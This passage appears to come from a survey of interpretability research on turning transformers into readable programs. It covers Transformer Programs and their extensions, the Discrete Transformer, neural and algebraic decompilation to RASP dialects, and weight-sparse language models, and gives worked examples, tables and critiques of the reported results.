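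Jiang and colleagues' system took a correct but clumsy Dyck-1 program, found a smaller one, and proved the two equivalent; the checking took about 42 seconds. It found nothing for several harder languages within the 300-second limit. More importantly, these programs come from a random search through C-RASP code, not from a trained network. Jiang and colleagues know of no way to restrict a transformer so that a C-RASP program can be extracted from it after training.

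A solver can also prove things that testing a list of inputs cannot. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, checked a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The checks covered 1,280 prompts and took 67 seconds. Somani points out that comparing answers on 1,280 prompts needs no solver. But the checks also proved that the choice stays the same if every coordinate of the final residual vector moves by up to 0.01, which covers infinitely many cases.

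To get that far, Somani had to remove the model's layer normalisation and replace the attention pattern of the circuit's one head with a written program. Circuits found in the unaltered network kept failing in much the same way as the histogram program. One circuit for choosing a closing bracket was right on all 256 prompts used to find it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A proof about a circuit also does not show how much the model depends on it. With the two attention heads that Somani first selected for replacement switched off, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, using other components.

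### Reading a program of two thousand lines

Having a model's exact program, knowing that it is correct and understanding how it works are three different things. The frequency-ranking program is the clearest case where we have the program but neither know that it is correct nor understand how it works.

Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should return 4, 3, 1, but it returns 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced how it produced the second answer. One head in the first layer correctly counts four 4s in the input. The classifier multiplies this count by a separate weight for each possible answer and adds the results to the scores from the program's other variables. The version retrained on more ties returns 4, 1, 1. In that version, the corresponding head correctly counts two 3s.

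| Contribution to the second answer | Original: 3 (correct) | Original: 4 (returned) | Retrained: 3 (correct) | Retrained: 1 (returned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other variables | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| The head's count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

In both programs, the other variables give the right answer a higher score than the one returned, but a correct count reverses the order. The error comes from how the classifier uses the count, not from the heads. Each weight is the same for every input, so a weight that helps on most lists can produce the wrong answer on this one.

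This only partly explains the error. The first row of the table is a sum over dozens of variables, some of which may also favour the wrong answer, so choosing another variable could have led to a different explanation. Later components also use the count, so subtracting its direct contribution is not the same as removing the head, as Lee and colleagues note. The retrained program's choice was also very close. Therejected answer 4 came second with 13.766, and the top two totals would have tied if rounded to two decimal places.

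The original program has 2,145 lines and the retrained one 2,022. Each has four layers of 16 heads and 8 MLPs, for a total of 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could explain particular mistakes but did not work out how either program ranks values. A component may pass its result to several later ones, and different inputs take different branches, so reading the components one at a time is not enough to understand either program.

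Size is only part of what makes the programs hard to understand. Oosterlaar and colleagues had trouble with the sorting program of about 300 lines, and found the flow of information in their own learned programs too hard to follow to draw firm conclusions. They thought their inexperience with RASP might partly explain this.

Some of the complexity may come from the permitted operations. A head can test whether two values match but not whether one position comes before another, which ranking needs to settle ties. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct ranking program by hand with only two layers, but it relies on a lookup table whose size grows roughly as $N^V$, where $N$ is the input length and $V$ the number of different values. For seven positions and six values, the table has over 100,000 entries. They do not claim that this is the shortest solution. The program shows that the architecture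 can represent a correct solution for short lists, given large enough MLPs and variables, but not that the trained models were large enough to hold one or that training could find it.

Even a program that is right on every input can work in an unexpected way. Lee and colleagues traced one of the retrained histogram programs on seven copies of 4, which it now answers correctly. Its counting head again reports seven, but the weights on this count favour the answer six. A second counting operation adds up the counts at all seven positions, which gives 49, and the weights on that number put seven ahead:

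| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| All other variables | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| The count, 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| The sum of the counts, 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

Someone who knew only that the program counts matching values would expect the count to decide the answer. On this input, six would score higher than seven if the sum did not contribute.

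## Later architectures for learning programs

Some of the clumsiness in learned programs comes from the rules that make them readable. For example, a head can match each query value with only one key value, and a counting head can return only whole numbers. Two later designs relax these rules. Adaptive Transformer Programs keep the original format and add more flexible parts. The Discrete Transformer stores ordinary numbers instead of categories, so a converter has to fit formulas to the network's behaviour because it can't copy the code directly from the weights.

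### Three additions to Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, changed how training settles on discrete choices, how heads select positions, and how they count.

Lai-Dang and colleagues gradually replace the noisy softmax of the original training with sparsemax, which can give an option a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax divides the scores by the temperature, as softmax does, and returns the closest set of weights that are not negative and add up to one. For a gate whose first option leads its second by 0.5, the first option's weight is:

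| Temperature | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1 |

Training uses a mixture of the two,

$$y = (1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{soft}} + \alpha\,y_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau_1 - \tau}{\tau_1 - \tau_2},$$

so that sparsemax takes over as the temperature $\tau$ falls from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. (An appendix to the paper reverses the limits, with pure sparsemax above $\tau_1$ and none below $\tau_2$, which contradicts the main text.) The temperature drops by a constant factor, so the handover comes early. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the starting and final temperatures of 3.0 and 0.01, sparsemax already has about 95% of the weight halfway through training.

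Uncertainty-aware attention combines the original matching rule with a continuous score, which lets several keys suit a query to different degrees:

$$A = g\,A_{\text{cat}} + (1-g)\,A_{\text{score}}.$$

A small network sets the gate $g$ using only the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the rule-based attention $A_{\text{cat}}$ and a reference. The reference starts out uniform and moves during training towards the single position that the rule favours. Lai-Dang and colleagues treat a large divergence as a sign of uncertainty, which should make the gate rely on the scores. Early in training this is backwards, because attention concentrated on one position, which indicates certainty, is furthest from the uniform reference. By the end, the rule-based attention and the reference are concentrated on nearly the same single position, so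 the divergence is close to zero on every input and the gate can hardly vary.

Position-aware attention adds a position-dependent amount to each value before the counting heads sum them, so a match at one position can contribute more than a match at another, and the total can be a fraction. This makes the heads more expressive but harder to convert, because the converter has to try every possible input to each MLP. With eight positions, a plain count has only nine possible values, but there can be 256 different sums if every position contributes its own amount.

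Lai-Dang and colleagues report shorter programs on every task they measured, and higher accuracy on most of the algorithmic ones:

| Task | Original: accuracy | Original: lines | Adaptive: accuracy | Adaptive: lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 66.78% | 586 | 91.81% | 513 |
| Frequency ranking | 76.44% | 1,334 | 80.80% | 894 |
| Reverse | 99.74% | 859 | 99.99% | 779 |
| Sort | 99.98% | 945 | 99.86% | 895 |
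| Sorting questions by topic | 84.2% | 5,520 | 83.6% | 827 |

The largest gain, on the double histogram, is due in large part to a weak baseline. Friedman and colleagues had reached 98.40% on that task with the original method, though they used more training data and chose their own model sizes.

The additions also seem to help only in combination. When each was used alone on frequency ranking, the smooth transition lowered accuracy to 73.61%, position-aware attention made almost no difference, and uncertainty-aware attention added less than a percentage point. The paper gives one accuracy for each combination, so some of these differences may come from random initialization.

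The published extracts of the shorter programs show each head as an ordinary matching rule, with no score function or gate. If a trained head still uses its scores, such a program leaves out part of how the head attends and is no longer an exact copy of the model.

### A reimplementation with the opposite result

In their October 2026 audit, Lee and colleagues tested the three additions on frequency ranking. Token accuracy averaged 64.98% over five random starts, compared with 81.78% for the original method at the same model size and training length. The best adaptive run reached 68.91%, 12 points below the worst original run.

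That gap is too consistent to be chance, but its cause is unclear because Lee and colleagues wrote their own implementation, introduced all three additions at once, and also changed how the model encodes categories and numbers. Their models had four layers with 16 heads each, while Lai-Dang and colleagues had chosen among models with two or three layers and four or eight heads. Given these differences, the result, which covers a single task, doesn't refute the published gains, but it shows that they don't automatically carry over to another implementation and a larger model.

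### A stream of plain numbers

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) moved further from the original design. Its Discrete Transformer stores each variable in the residual stream as a single number, and each head or MLP appends one more. A model with one input and two layers, each with two heads and three MLPs, ends with 1 + 2 × 5 = 11 numbers at each position, compared with 221 dimensions for the best Transformer Program for sorting. As before, gates select which variables each head or MLP reads, and training uses Lai-Dang and colleagues' smooth transition to make the selections discrete.

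Attention heads only move numbers between positions. A head expands one number at each position into a vector and compares the current position's vector with each of the others. It then adds a learned preference for certain distances, picks one position, and copies a number from there unchanged. The head thus acts as a pointer, for example to the previous position.

The MLPs do most of the arithmetic. Each takes two numbers, passes them through a few ReLU units and returns one number. The model's answer is a weighted sum of everything in the stream, and training minimises its squared error. Because the answer is a number rather than one of a fixed set of labels, the model can't fail the way the histogram program did when it had no label for seven.

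Limiting each MLP to two inputs keeps its formula simple, but the network must then build larger computations in steps, which it may not learn in training. On the parity of the last three bits (whether their sum is odd), a small two-layer model had a root mean squared error of 0.47, hardly better than always answering ½. Two layers are enough in principle, because the first can compute the parity of two bits and the second can combine it with the third bit. When Zhang and colleagues gave each MLP three inputs, the error fell to nearly zero.

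### From the network to a formula

The extraction procedure treats heads and MLPs differently. For each head, Zhang and colleagues record where it attends on validation data and test two hypotheses. The first is that the head nearly always attends the same number of positions back (a fixed offset), and the second is that it attends to the largest or smallest of the last few values (a windowed extreme). They can add other patterns when a task needs them, such as looking up a value by its key.

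For each MLP they use symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. Their tool, PySR, mutates and recombines candidate formulas over many generations and keeps those that are accurate and simple. The last step works backwards from the output, dropping variables with very small output weights and replacing each remaining variable with its rule or formula until only the inputs are left.

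Their program for the parity of the last two bits shows how the pieces fit together. Here `V0` is the current bit, and two heads both copy the previous one:

```
V1 = previous(V0)
V2 = previous(V0)
V3 = 3.57 * (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

Multiplying this out gives

$$y_t \approx 0.99\,(x_t + x_{t-1}) - 2.00\,x_t x_{t-1} + 0.01.$$

| Previous bit | Current bit | `V3` | Output | Correct answer |
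|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0 |

The remaining errors are small enough that rounding the printed coefficients to two decimal places could explain them. Zhang and colleagues simplify the program to $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, which is exactly the parity of two bits.

But the MLP cannot be computing this product in general. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it can match a product at particular points but not across a whole region. The search used only four combinations of bits, and many other formulas fit those equally well, including $|x_t - x_{t-1}|$ and $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t + x_{t-1} - 1)$. If an experimenter replaced both bits with their average of ½, the product formula would give ½, while these two would give 0 and 1. The extracted program for the logical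 "and" of two bits divides by `V1 - 0.52`, so its formula would diverge at an input of 0.52, which no ReLU network does.

The formula for the larger of the last two numbers is more plausible as a mechanism. Zhang and colleagues allowed ReLU in the search and obtained $x_{t-1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1})$, which a ReLU network can compute exactly.

### Comparison with a recurrent network

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) had already used symbolic regression to turn networks into code. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a hidden state forward. MIPS looks for the smallest network that solves the task, simplifies its weights, and checks whether the hidden states form clusters representing bits or a grid representing whole numbers. If they do, it converts the network's update rule into a lookup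 table and searches for a formula that reproduces it.

To compute the parity of the last two bits, MIPS produced a program that stores the previous bit and takes its exclusive or with the current bit. For binary addition, it found the usual method of carrying a bit. Michaud and colleagues translated the addition program by hand into Dafny, a language for verified software, and proved it correct for all pairs of ten-bit numbers.

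Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Programs from MIPS scored 100% on 21 of them. Programs from the Discrete Transformer scored 100% on 20 of those 21 and 99% on the other, binary addition. Neither method reached 100% on the remaining three tasks, where the Discrete Transformer's programs scored 98% (balanced brackets), 67% (binary division by three) and 2% (motion in a magnetic field). The Discrete Transformer also produced accurate programs for five tasks with fractional values, such as a moving average. MIPS cannot handle these tasks because it assumes a finite set of hidden states.

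The choice of tasks favours both methods. MIPS solved only 32 of the 62 tasks in its original benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues left out tasks, such as recognising palindromes, whose rules PySR's standard operators cannot express.

Cumulative tasks also differ for the two networks. For a running sum, the Discrete Transformer's input includes the earlier totals, so it only has to add the next number to the latest total. Its program fetches the next number from nine positions back, which is correct only for lists of ten. The recurrent network has to maintain the total itself. The MIPS program starts from 884, subtracts each number and returns 884 minus the result, which is an odd method but works for a list of any length.

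### Settling on a program, and steering it

To see when the network becomes discrete, Zhang and colleagues tracked the loss of the soft network, the extra loss from making its choices discrete, and the share of gates that already preferred their final input. The soft loss fell first, and the extra loss disappeared somewhat later, as the gates settled. The delay was clearest on harder tasks such as simulating a spring. This fits the audit's finding that an accurate soft network can yield a poor program if the program is extracted too early. Cooling a large model for the spring task over 100 passes through the data instead of 25 reduced its mean squared error from 0.0037 to 0.0000004.

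Spare capacity made the programs longer without making them more accurate, because several heads or MLPs learned the same job. A small penalty on the output weights removed much of the duplication. In four-layer models, the penalty shortened the program for summing the last two numbers from 78 lines to 22, and the spring program from 96 to 34.

Zhang and colleagues could also steer the network towards a different program for the same task. When they removed all the MLPs from the model that finds the larger of two numbers, a head learned to attend to the larger one and copy it. The spring task normally leads to the rule

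$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t.$$

When they hid the two most recent outputs, the network learned

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$$

instead. The rules are equivalent, because applying the first one to $y_{t-1}$ and substituting the result gives the second. Pairs of models like these would make good test cases for interpretability methods, since their answers are the same and only their internal workings can tell them apart.

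### Exact copies and fitted formulas

The Python code that Friedman and colleagues extract behaves exactly like the discrete network, including its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues aim instead for what they call abstract program recovery. They treat a head as attending to a fixed offset if enough of its attention goes there, and the program then applies that offset everywhere. The result is far easier to read than 2,000 lines of branches, but it is a hypothesis about what the network does.

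The published errors do not fully test that hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues present them as a measure of how faithful the extraction is, but they appear to compare the program with the correct answers rather than with the network. On binary division by three, the program's root mean squared error is 0.469, which is the square root of the network's mean squared error of 0.220. By this measure, a program would score worse for copying the network's wrong answers than for correcting them.

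Pruning small output weights widens the gap between program and network. In the program for the difference between the last two numbers, pruning removed 11 of the 33 lines, and the error fell from 0.00000002 to zero because the pruned program omits small contributions that the network makes. These omissions hardly matter for predicting answers, but if the program were used as an answer key, a tool that correctly detected one of those contributions would be marked wrong.

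Some heads match neither attention pattern. In the model for logical "and", one head attends in no recognisable way, but its output is not used by any later part of the model or in the final sum, so leaving it out changes nothing. Other unmatched heads affect the output through very small weights, so dropping them is an approximation.

The discrete network still provides an exact ground truth, since its gates and weights show which numbers each part takes as input and how much each contributes to the answer. Researchers could score circuit-finding tools against this ground truth and use the formulas only as summaries, valid for the kinds of input used to fit them.

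## Extracting programs from ordinarily trained transformers

Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer can be converted into code because their designers restricted what the weights could do. Ordinary training has no such restrictions, so no short program might describe how an ordinary transformer works. In that case, every model built to follow a short program would be unrealistic in a way that compression and retraining cannot fix. The most direct way to find out is to decompile ordinary transformers, which means recovering programs from their weights.

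### A decompiler trained on compiled models

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained one transformer to decompile others. This requires many examples of weights paired with the program they implement. Such pairs hardly exist for ordinary networks, but Tracr makes them easy to produce. They generated random RASP programs, compiled them, and kept about 533,000 pairs. The programs have 5 to 12 lines, and the compiled models have 8 to 42 weight matrices. The decompiler, adapted from OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper, takes in each matrix as one token and writes the program piece by piece.

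On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced about 30% exactly when it was given the correct beginning of the program at every step. When it had to continue from its own output, it reproduced 26% exactly, but 73% of its programs behaved like the originals. For example, in one pair, one program took the absolute value of a variable and the other replaced negative values with zero, which made no difference because the variable was a count and so never negative.

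The 73% may include programs that compute the right outputs in a different way. In a sample of the data, about 60% of the programs gave the same outputs as another program, although only about 5% were exact duplicates.

Compiled weights are unusually easy to decompile. Their variables line up with the axes and Tracr reuses the same blocks, so a given operation leaves a similar pattern of zeros and other values wherever it occurs, which a decompiler can learn to recognise. Rotating the residual stream would scramble most of these patterns without changing the program, and an ordinary network's features can point in any direction and overlap. Thurnherr and Riesen note that trained weights are dense and unstructured, and suggest training on compressed Tracr models as a step towards decompiling them. Their decompiler is also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles.

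### Rewriting a transformer as a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses algebra instead of a second network to translate the weights of ordinary transformers into a new dialect, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). In D-RASP, `select` gives each position a numerical score, rather than marking it as selected or not as in the original RASP. `aggregate` then applies a softmax to the scores, as a real attention head does, so a program can give the tokens it attends to different weights.

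Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold one-hot codes for the token and its position. Write $t_i$ and $p_i$ for their values at position $i$. A transformer in the style of GPT-2 starts with the residual vector $Et_i + Pp_i$, where $E$ and $P$ are learned embedding matrices. If $Q$ and $K$ are the query and key matrices of a head in the first layer, its score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is

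$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^T\, Q^T K\, (Et_j + Pp_j).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms:

$$t_i^T(E^TQ^TKE)\,t_j + t_i^T(E^TQ^TKP)\,p_j + p_i^T(P^TQ^TKE)\,t_j + p_i^T(P^TQ^TKP)\,p_j.$$

Each term becomes one `select`, and the matrix in its brackets becomes a human-readable table. In the first table, the entry in row "a" and column "b" is the score for a query with token "a" and a key with token "b". The other three tables relate tokens to positions, positions to tokens, and positions to positions.

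These tables don't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream turns $E$ into $RE$, $Q$ into $QR^T$ and $K$ into $KR^T$, and the rotations cancel. The size of the tables depends on the vocabulary and the maximum length, not on the width of the stream. If the directions for two tokens overlap, the entries already include the interference, so the features don't need to be separated first. Separating them is the main obstacle for a decompiler that looks for patterns in raw weights.

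The head's output splits in the same way. One `aggregate` gives the share of attention on each token, and another gives the share on each position. An MLP then computes a fifth variable from these two and from `token` and `pos`, and a `project` operation turns each of the five into scores for the next token. A model with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines: four selectors, two aggregations, one MLP, five projections and a final softmax that adds up the scores.

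Layer normalisation does not fit into this scheme. It divides the residual vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the variables at once. Huang and colleagues assume that they can replace this varying divisor with a constant:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma^2(x)$ their variance, and $\gamma'$ the new constant. They prove that every GPT-2-style transformer that satisfies this assumption has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs, and the proof shows how to calculate the program from the weights. Whether a particular network satisfies the assumption is an empirical matter.

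### From sixteen million lines to three

The theorem applies to messy networks too, so it doesn't show that trained transformers are simple. The exact program needs a separate variable for every path through the network, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

In a model with four heads per layer, each head adds its own version of both starting variables, which brings the total to ten. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into a sum of smaller MLPs with one input each, which adds a transformed version of each of the ten and makes 20. Each further layer multiplies the number by ten again. The fourth layer therefore starts with 2,000 variables, and each of its heads needs a selector for every pair of them, or four million selectors. The full program for this model has 16,201,616 lines.

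Huang and colleagues prune the model before expanding it into paths, so they never have to write out the full expansion. They attach a trainable gate to each connection between heads and MLPs, and replace the signal with a learned constant wherever the gate closes. Training keeps the outputs close to the original model's while penalising every connection that stays open. They then expand the remaining connections into paths, prune again, and do the same for the individual selectors. They also learn the constants for layer normalisation during this process.

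Next, they try to replace the learned tables and MLPs with simple operations from a library. A table might become "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position", and an MLP might become "keep only the largest entry". In the published programs, the replacement worked for 34% of the selectors, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLPs. To understand the rest, a reader has to study heat maps and sample inputs.

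An extraction counts as successful if the program agrees with the original network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as agreement only if both give the same answer at every scored position. Huang and colleagues compare the program with the network rather than with the correct answers, so correcting the network's mistakes does not improve the program's score. In two of the 22 published programs, the library operations lowered agreement to 80% and 86% after pruning, so the threshold appears to apply mainly to the pruned program.

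If the pruned program and the network produce the same outputs, that is better evidence of a shared mechanism than usual, because the program is made of parts of the network, with constants replacing the rest. But the constants are chosen to make the program work, which weakens the evidence, and replacing a learned table with a tidier one weakens it further.

### How an ordinary transformer sorts

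The sorting model has one layer and one head. It receives a list of different numbers followed by a separator, and writes them out in order, one at a time. The extracted program has five lines:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=A)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1)
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

`A` is a learned table of scores. Its entries are highest where the key is slightly larger than the query, so each number attends mostly to the next larger number in the list. The separator attends to the smallest number. The MLP in the third line then keeps the largest entry. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9:

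| Current token | Where most of the attention goes | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | spread out, as no number is larger | end of sequence |

This method has little in common with the human-written RASP program, which counts the smaller tokens, or with the 300 lines of rough rules in the learned Transformer Program. The comparison is not quite fair, because this model's input includes the last number it wrote, so it only has to find the next one. The extracted program matches the network on 90% of inputs, which is just enough.

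Another extracted program determines which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. The attention head attends equally to everything so far, so its output gives only the shares of the string that are opening brackets, closing brackets and bos. Because there is always exactly one bos, the other shares can be measured against its share. After four opening brackets and one closing one, the shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The excess of opening brackets is 3/6, or three times the share of bos, so one more may follow. The MLP allows an opening bracket only while the excess is less than four times the share of bos. Tracr's compiled models also count using the share of attention that goes to bos, but a person designed that method.

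### Which models gave short programs

Huang and colleagues chose their tasks to test a theory about length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. According to this theory, a transformer generalises to longer inputs if a short program of a certain kind can solve the task. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the version based on C-RASP, the counting-based relative of RASP, the most predictive one known to its authors. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate up to 500 if C-RASP could express the language, and got steadily worse with length if it could not.

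Those results link a network's behaviour to the existence of a program, but they don't show that the network runs that program. D-RASP is well suited to checking whether it does, because a restricted form, with rounded values and no position variable, can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

Huang and colleagues trained models with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and decompiled them on inputs of up to 150. These are some of the programs they found:

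| Task | Lines | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 3 | 99% |
| Sort | 5 | 90% |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 7 | 97% |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | 7 | 94% |
| Reverse a string without repeated tokens | 9 | 98% |
| Copy a string without repeated pairs | 9 | 91% |
| Count from one number to another | 10 | 92% |
| Brackets nested up to 4 deep | 4 | 99% |
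| Brackets nested up to 12 deep | 14 | 99% |

(The figure for copying without repeated tokens is puzzling. The network and the program both solve the task more than 99% of the time, so they should agree on more than 94% of inputs.)

The program for copying a string without repeated tokens is an induction head, the same mechanism that Friedman and colleagues found in a Transformer Program. The program for the most frequent letter computes how often each letter occurs and picks the one with the highest frequency. Huang and colleagues extracted equivalent three-line programs from a one-layer model and from the four-layer model with more than 16 million lines, so a deep network can still run a simple algorithm.

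Huang and colleagues had more success decompiling models that generalised to longer inputs. On eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one model generalised, and they could decompile all the generalising models in their main set. On the other three tasks (parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeats), no model generalised and they could decompile none. For each of 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), they kept only the model that generalised best. Of these 17 models, 14 generalised. Huang and colleagues decompiled nine of the 14 and none of the other three.

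The clearest contrast is between two models trained to count from one number to another, which differ only in learning rate. Both are perfect on the lengths used in training. One is also 94.8% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, and it was decompiled into a short program. The other gets none of those inputs right and could not be decompiled.

The link between generalising and being decompilable is less exact across random starts. Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different random starts on each of the eight tasks. On the most frequent letter, all ten generalised and decompiled to the same program, although pruning had left different connections. On copying without repeated pairs, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On the interleaved majority votes, two could be decompiled although none of the ten reached 90% on the longest inputs.

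The programs also seem to be stable across pruning runs. Huang and colleagues pruned each model repeatedly with different penalties. For 17 of 21 models, every successful run gave the published set of connections, a subset of it or a superset of it.

A model's program can change during training with almost no change in its accuracy. At step 3,300, the model that copies strings without repeated pairs matched the current and previous tokens separately and added the two scores. By the end of training, an MLP merged three neighbouring tokens into one variable before the matching. Accuracy on the longest inputs was 99.8% at step 3,300 and 99.7% at the end.

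These results show that ordinary training can produce a network that runs a simple program, but not how often it does. For each task, Huang and colleagues tried many model sizes and training settings and kept the model that generalised best. That makes sense for testing the theory, but it favours the models most likely to contain a simple program.

### What a failed extraction means

A failed extraction could mean that the network has no simple program or that the method missed it. Huang and colleagues favour the first explanation for models that do not generalise. Such a model may rely on a collection of heuristics that happens to work on short inputs, and so have no short program to find. They describe these failures as a scientific insight rather than a shortcoming of the method.

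One objection is that the test is too strict, because the program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including long ones on which the network makes erratic mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore took six models that were almost perfect on the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and required agreement only up to 50 tokens. Three of the six could be decompiled under this looser requirement, so those networks do have a simple description on inputs where they work well. For the other three, agreement stayed close to zero once layer normalisation was made linear.

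Huang and colleagues tested whether layer normalisation was the only obstacle, since networks usually fail at the step that makes it linear. They pruned the failed models with their original normalisation in place, and most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90% agreement. This supports their explanation, though it shows only that this pruning method found no small set of connections.

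The five failures among the formal-language models that did generalise are harder to explain in this way. One of these models, for brackets nested up to three deep, was correct on every test, and Huang and colleagues extracted programs for depths of two, four and twelve. It would be strange if only depth three needed a complicated program. More likely, this network uses normalisation in its calculation, which D-RASP cannot represent when the divisor has to be constant. A language with an operation for normalisation might describe the network in a few lines.

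Another of the five languages consists of strings of 0, 1 and 2 in which only 2s follow the last 0. C-RASP cannot express this language, so the theory predicts that the model will fail on it. The model did surprisingly well, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings were too easy.

A successful extraction is therefore good evidence that a network runs something close to the program, but we learn little from a single failure. Failures are informative mainly through the pattern across many models and through pairs like the two counting models.

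### Small models and language models

All these networks are small, with at most four layers, four heads per layer and 256 dimensions, and each learned a single formal task. They use absolute positions, with a learned vector for each position. Many current language models encode positions differently, but Huang and colleagues chose the older scheme because the theory of length generalisation is best developed for it. The vocabularies are also small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single token-to-token table would have 2.5 billion entries.

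In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues say that a whole language model probably cannot be decompiled into a short program, but that it may contain short subprograms. Induction heads are the best example so far, since researchers have found them in real language models. Nobody has yet applied the full method to a language model.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) takes a more limited approach to language models. It uses short programs to predict where a single attention head attends. The best programs overlap with the observed attention patterns by up to 99%. Replacing a head with a program harms the model's predictions less when the overlap is closer. The weights still determine what the head copies and how later layers use it, and the paper leaves a complete symbolic description of a language model to future work.

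## Language models trained to have readable parts

A short program can describe a small network that sorts numbers or matches brackets, but such networks do not process ordinary language. Several groups have instead trained language models on natural text or code while limiting how many parts of the model can contribute to any one computation. The training does not prescribe a circuit, as SIIT does, and no converter turns the trained model into a program, as one does for Transformer Programs. The limits determine the model's units, but researchers still have to work out the algorithm.

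### Setting almost all the weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models whose neurons have only a few connections each. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gradients still reached the zeroed weights, so these could become nonzero again.

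A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many coordinates. Gao and colleagues also set three quarters of the activations to zero wherever a layer reads or writes. Most of their models have eight layers and 2,048 residual dimensions, and all learned to predict Python code.

To find circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. The nodes of a circuit are individual neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads or writes one residual coordinate. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, an optimiser learns to select a small set of nodes that still solves the task. It mean-ablates every other node, replacing its activation with the average over the training data.

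### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Python code often contains text such as `("hello")` or `('hello')`, and the tokeniser treats the bracket and the opening mark as one token. The first MLP turns this token into two signals, one that detects any opening mark and one that gives its type:

| Opening token | Detector | Type | Predicted ending |
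|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | positive | positive | `")` |
| `('` | positive | negative | `')` |

In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The last token's query is always positive and roughly the same, so the head attends to the opening mark rather than the text in between, and copies the type to the last position. The sign of the copied value then determines the ending.

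The head's query is only roughly constant. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant on all their training text, the loss rose 18% as much as it did when they removed the head's output. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The circuit explains how the model closes strings, but not everything these components do.

A second circuit led to a prediction about new inputs. To choose between `]` and `]]`, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and another compares the average with a fixed threshold. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model forget that it is inside a nested list. The complete, unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. (The bracket program that Huang and colleagues decompiled also uses averages, but it compares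 them with the share of attention on bos, which shrinks at the same rate.)

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that seemed simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

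### Smaller circuits at a high price

At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Part of this reduction comes from counting every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes as an edge, since nearly all of these weights are nonzero in an ordinary model and most are zero in a sparse one.

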